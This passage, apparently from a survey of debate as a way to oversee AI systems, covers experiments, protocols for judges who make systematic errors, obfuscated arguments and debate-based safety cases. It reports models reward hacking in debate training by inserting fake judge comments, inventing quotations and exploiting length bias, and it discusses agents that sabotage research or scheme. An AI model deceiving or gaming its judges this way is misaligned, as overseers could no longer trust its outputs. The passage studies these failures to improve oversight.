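In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Because these two pairs differed from the others in both respects, the experiment can't show whether a better critic or a judge who checks would be enough alone. The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions.

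Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the successful pairs, judges' false positive rates fell by 7 to 10 points.

The critic's opening statement provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. For these tasks, debate therefore worked much like the written critiques that helped human raters find flaws in summaries and code. A judge can test a counterexample to a program, whatever it thought of the program before. But in a dispute about COVID-19 or the history of aviation, a judge who can't look anything up often has to decide which debater to believe.

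### Debate in training

A judge can be accurate at first and become less so as a model learns what the judge will accept. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human raters. Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

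They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the model's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which wrote a short case against the solution before the vote. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

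Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the accuracy of the answers eventually fell. The model learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or an imaginary critic. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained them. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the solver kept most of what it had learned. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained with an answer key. The stability matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training before accuracy fell.

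The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials its criticisms grew longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the criticisms to between 50 and 150 words. They think models will usually learn to exploit the judge in debate training unless developers restrict them.

When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate, even though the solver used bold text and accusations too. A solver trained against the weakened judge with this extra round got nearly as many final answers right as one trained against the normal judge without the extra round. So a rebuttal helped in training, at least when the judge was weak, unlike in Elasky's tests.

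The researchers also showed the judge two solutions at once, as in RLHF comparisons, but the model learned to exploit the judge faster than it did with one solution at a time. Asking the model to set out its solution in numbered steps did not help either.

In a separate test, the critic earned rewards for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether by attacking a solution or defending it. It learned this slowly, although another version of the critic could learn to recognise correct solutions well. The difficulty was persuading the judge, which may have been slow to change its verdicts or inconsistent in them.

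The judge in these experiments ruled on the final answer, not the reasoning. If a solution reached the right answer through a bad argument, a critic who exposed the flaw was supposed to lose. A judge who accepted the criticism therefore had to work out the answer independently to know who should win. That is much harder than checking one faulty step, and it loses part of the advantage that debate has in the prime-number example. Kenton and colleagues also measured only whether final answers were right, so their results don't show whether debate training improved the arguments.

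## Can a debate protocol tolerate systematic errors by its judges?

In theory, a debate can reach the right verdict even when all its judges make the same mistakes. The mistakes must be rare among the questions the debaters ask the judges, and the winning argument must not depend on a small group of answers. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) turned this idea into a rule for debates. The hardest part is knowing whether the mistakes are rare enough.

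### Human judgement as an oracle

The theory of debate treats human judgement as an oracle, a source that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. A disputed claim can be split into parts, and those parts split again, until each part is a question that a person can answer. If every claim has ten parts and there are six levels of splitting, the result is a million questions. That is too many to ask people, so the debaters follow a single branch and the judge answers only the question at the end of it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, compare this with Go. One game between strong players is evidence of who is better, even though it follows only one of many possible lines of play.

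The question left for the judge can be very small. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference, whose logic the judge can check without understanding every term.

At best, then, a debate gives the same answer as asking people all million questions. In an online comment, Irving points out that if people are systematically biased, even asking all of them may be unsafe. Better debaters would only reproduce the resulting mistakes more accurately. In a debate about the Monty Hall problem, for example, judges might reject the step where door B becomes twice as likely as door A to hide the prize. The honest debater would then have to win without asking them about that step, perhaps by using the 300 imaginary games described earlier.

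*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) leaves as an open problem whether debate could still work if the oracle were wrong about an arbitrary set of questions of limited size.

### Letting the challenger overrule some answers

Irving's 2025 proposal has two debaters: Alice, who argues that a claim is true, and Bob, who tries to refute it.

1. Developers choose a distribution of questions, $\mu$, and assume that people answer at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them wrongly.
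2. Bob chooses a rule $R$ that marks the questions he wants to overrule, with $R(x)=1$ for a marked question $x$. He can mark at most the same fraction: $\Pr_{x\sim\mu}(R(x)=1)\le\varepsilon$.
3. Alice and Bob debate. Whenever they reach a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.
4. Alice wins only if her claim still comes out true.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives the worst choice Bob could make.

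Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, so people are wrong about at most 100 of them and Bob can overrule 100 answers. Alice's claim is true if the correct answer to most of a particular 300 questions is "yes", and people say "yes" to 260. Bob can overrule 100 of those, but that leaves 160, still a majority, so Alice wins. The developer can trust the result because if her claim were false, at most 150 of the correct answers would be "yes", and people would have been wrong about at least 110 questions, more than the assumption allows.

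If people had said "yes" to only 240, Bob could have cut the number to 140 and won, even if Alice's claim was true. An argument that needs ten "yes" answers out of ten would also fail, because Bob would only have to change one. The protocol rejects some true claims to keep out false ones, so a win for Bob doesn't show that a claim is false.

Bob's rule has to cover every possible question, which makes it far too long to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Developers can ask Cliff whether to overrule a question, and reset it each time so that earlier questions don't affect its answers. They can also test Cliff on a random sample of questions from $\mu$ to check that it doesn't overrule too many. But Cliff would need to have thought through a great deal in advance, which could be very hard. Irving is also unsure how much of the result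 holds for debaters with limited computing power.

### When every question comes from the bad 1%

We can't interpret an error rate of 1% without knowing which questions it covers. Suppose people get 100 of 10,000 ordinary questions wrong, and all 100 are about conditional probability. If developers then train models to win debates, a model defending a falsehood does best when the dispute ends on a question that people get wrong, so after enough training every debate might end on one of those 100. People would then be wrong about every question the debaters ask them, even though their error rate on ordinary questions is still 1%.

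Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters produce. Bob's 1% limit could apply to either, and in this example neither works:

| Bob's limit applies to | What Bob can overrule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | All 100 questions that the debates use | No argument that rests on them can win, even for a true claim |
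| Questions asked in debates | One in 100 of those questions | Nearly all the wrong answers stand, and false claims can win |

The protocol is safe but useless for these debates if the limit applies to ordinary questions. If the limit applies to debate questions, the protocol is unsafe, because people are wrong about 100% of those questions rather than the assumed 1%.

Developers can always find the induced distribution by running the trained debaters and recording what they ask, but they may not know the natural distribution. In both cases the judges' error rate remains an assumption, and measuring it on ordinary questions before training is weak evidence of how often judges will err on the questions they face afterwards.

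### Objections to the proposal

In a reply to Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$, since for many of the questions there are no true answers to compare with people's answers. Irving suggested that developers could sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on teams of experts with plenty of time, and use those answers to estimate the error rate. This also requires knowing $\mu$, which Irving concedes is hard. Alternatively, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the protocol stops being useful for the task, then lower it slightly, though Irving admits that this option "isn't amazing".

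Expert teams would not reveal mistakes that the experts share. Raising $\varepsilon$ as far as possible shows how much error the protocol can guard against while staying useful, but it doesn't measure how often people are wrong. If the protocol stops being useful at 2% and people are wrong 5% of the time, the developer would settle on a value just below 2% and see no sign that it was too low.

Wei Dai also doubted that many arguments could survive. He imagined a debate about one particular computer program, with the human oracle replaced by one that determines whether any given program will eventually stop. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers would be relevant to that debate, so Bob could overrule all of them. Alice would then lose unless she could prove her claim without the oracle. Irving did not address this objection in his reply.

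The objection also applies to the example with 10,000 questions. Alice won because her argument rested on 300 questions, and Bob could overrule only 100. If it had rested on the majority answer to 200 or fewer questions, she would have lost even if people had answered "yes" to all of them. Measuring $\varepsilon$ over questions on the same topic would let Bob overrule fewer answers, but people may be wrong more often about that topic.

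Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, wanted a more detailed model of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and manipulation pushes the mistakes in a particular direction. In a debate, the models word the questions to win, so judges could make mistakes more often than they did when tested with neutral wording.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, suggest making arguments more robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Both would remove some errors, but not a misconception that most people hold however the question is phrased. For results that don't depend on a few answers, their method needs only one model, with no opponent. If changing 1% of the answers would never change a result, a model has to misreport more than 1% of what people would say to change it. A checker who compares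 300 random answers with what people really say would find at least one misreported answer about 95% of the time. This check exposes a model that misrepresents human judgement, but not mistakes in the judgement itself.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate can fail even if judges never make a mistake. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and described the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater gives a long argument containing a flaw that neither debater can find, so the judge never sees a step that is clearly wrong.

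Suppose Alice claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time. Alice splits the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but not which, so he has to guess. Considering only the smaller factor, he has a one in ten chance of picking its range, and then has to guess again when Alice splits that range into ten. The chance that he has guessed correctly every time after six rounds is one in a million. If he has guessed wrong, the judge finds that Alice's last claim is true.

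In the earlier example about counting the primes up to 100, Bob could win because he could count the primes in each half himself. The judge can't side with Bob just because he says there must be a flaw somewhere, since Bob could say that about a sound argument too.

Alice could instead write out the whole argument in steps that people can check, as in the 2023 protocol. But according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the written-out argument can be far too long for a model to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short.

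### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob estimates how likely it is that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
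3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the parts of that subclaim, until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she is wrong. Her reward in the last round is

$$s\,(h - p)$$

where $p$ is Bob's probability, $h$ is 1 if the human judge accepts the subclaim and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right".

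Suppose again that one of the ten ranges contains a factor and, for simplicity, that a judge could check a whole range at once. Bob gives each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she has to pick a range blindly. If she says Bob's estimate is "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. She also starts at a disadvantage, because part of her reward depends on how closely Bob's opening estimate agrees with her answer.

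In the earlier rounds, Alice earns a reward for noticing when Bob's probabilities for the parts don't fit his probability for the whole. The possible rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late still comes out ahead.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. An honest Alice must know the right answer to every subclaim. Bob must know roughly what Alice knows, and Irving says this means using the same model or a similar one for both. Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. The upper bound on the amount he needs includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so each claim must be split into only a few subclaims.

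The argument must also be stable. If each subclaim has at most a chance $\delta$ of flipping between true and false, the conclusion must have at most a chance $\rho\delta$ of flipping, for some small number $\rho$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. If a conclusion needs all 99 steps of an argument to be right, $\rho$ is 99, and Bob can defeat even a sound argument by doubting each step a little. The protocol therefore works better for evidence from many studies than for long proofs.

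Without stability, the protocol becomes less useful but not less safe, because it rejects unstable arguments for true and false claims alike. Its guarantee also holds on average, so well-trained debaters should answer nearly all questions correctly, but the judge may still get some debates wrong. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected the error.

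None of this protects against judges who share a mistake. Human judges still decide the last subclaim, so if they wrongly reject it, the protocol penalises an honest Bob for correctly thinking it probable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they want future protocols to address.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the subclaims, Bob can point this out and win immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and Alice has to defend it.

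In the drug example, if Alice's claim is false, at least a quarter of the studies she counts as support must be wrong, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a bad one. If she says that only 50 of the 99 studies support the drug, one mistake could reverse the result, so Bob wins by objecting.

With three levels of splitting and $\rho$ equal to 4, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, and 200 debates would expose it at least 96% of the time. If each split had 99 parts, asking people about every end point could take nearly a million questions. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average as in prover–estimator debate. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments if it treats human judgement as a black box.

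The proof defines the judges' answers as correct. Suppose instead that judges wrongly reject 1% of the true subclaims they see. An honest Alice would have an 87% chance of losing at least one of 200 debates. A developer could allow a few losses, but an honest Alice would lose two on average, and a dishonest Alice might lose only about three.

### How little the judge has to read

A judge may need to read very little of a debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how many bits, or single yes-or-no pieces of information, the judge must inspect. In their basic method, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads where Bob is pointing and checks only that step. For a computation with $m$ steps, this takes at most

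$$\log_2 m + 3$$

bits, or about 23 for a million steps. More generally, for any problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the size of the input.

These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge applies a fixed procedure without error. They don't show what happens when the procedure has to consult human values. Reading so little saves the judge work, but it makes each judgement matter more. If the judge is wrong about the one step that Bob picks, the verdict can be wrong even if everyone would have agreed about the other 999,999 steps.

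### Judge error in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI research agent that works inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for example by producing false results. They would train the agent through debate and argue that it has learned to debate well, that good debating makes it mostly honest, that continued training keeps it honest, and that a few mistakes would not cause a disaster.

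Human error threatens the link between good debating and honesty. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. These could come from people, or from an AI model that stands in for human judges and predicts their judgments badly, perhaps even on purpose.

Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring people's errors in trial debates. In mathematics, developers could compare verdicts with known answers, though the results might not carry over to subjects without known answers. In those subjects, developers could look for known biases, but people may have biases nobody has identified. It is also unclear how low the error rate would need to be. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest things to secure, and say that the whole argument "is not strong with current techniques". They limit the argument to questions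 about AI research that involve no value judgements, where they expect less systematic bias.

Correct judgements at every end point would still not guarantee a correct conclusion. A debater could use the same word in different senses in different subclaims. If each judge sees only one end point, nobody may notice the inconsistency.

Buhl and colleagues suggest giving judges better tools, letting debaters block claims that people tend to misjudge, and finding the right number and type of judges. Diverse juries could help because people with different training and experience are less likely to share a mistake. By the formula for correlated errors given earlier, a jury of any size is worth at most five independent judges when the correlation is 0.2, but up to 20 when it is 0.05. Making a jury more diverse could therefore help more than making it larger, though not with a misconception shared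 by people of every background. A developer could treat disagreement between judges from different backgrounds as a reason to investigate.

### Shared errors in automated research

AI companies may rely on AI agents to do much of the research on whether new models are safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Much of the work has no clear standard of success, and the people who judge it make systematic errors. Agents trained on human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. In many fields, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here a company might release a dangerous model before anyone found them.

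Even if each study is sound, the overall assessment could be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden aim. If each paper had an independent 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten were misleading would be one in ten billion. But if all ten relied on one assumption that had a 10% chance of being false, that chance would be at least 10%. Papers can share assumptions and methods, the agents that write them can share training data, and their human reviewers can share biases. Some of these connections will be hard to spot.

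Bowkis and colleagues think that existing debate protocols don't handle systematic errors by judges well. Debate splits a claim into parts that a simple rule can recombine, whereas a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain findings whose errors are related. Even after the split, some parts will need difficult judgements on which experts disagree.

The stability condition allows for related errors, but this weakens its guarantee. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, and each of the 66 has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that enough of them are wrong to overturn the majority is about 1 in 5,000. Because the stability condition has to cover every way the errors could be related, it guarantees only that this chance is at most 39%.
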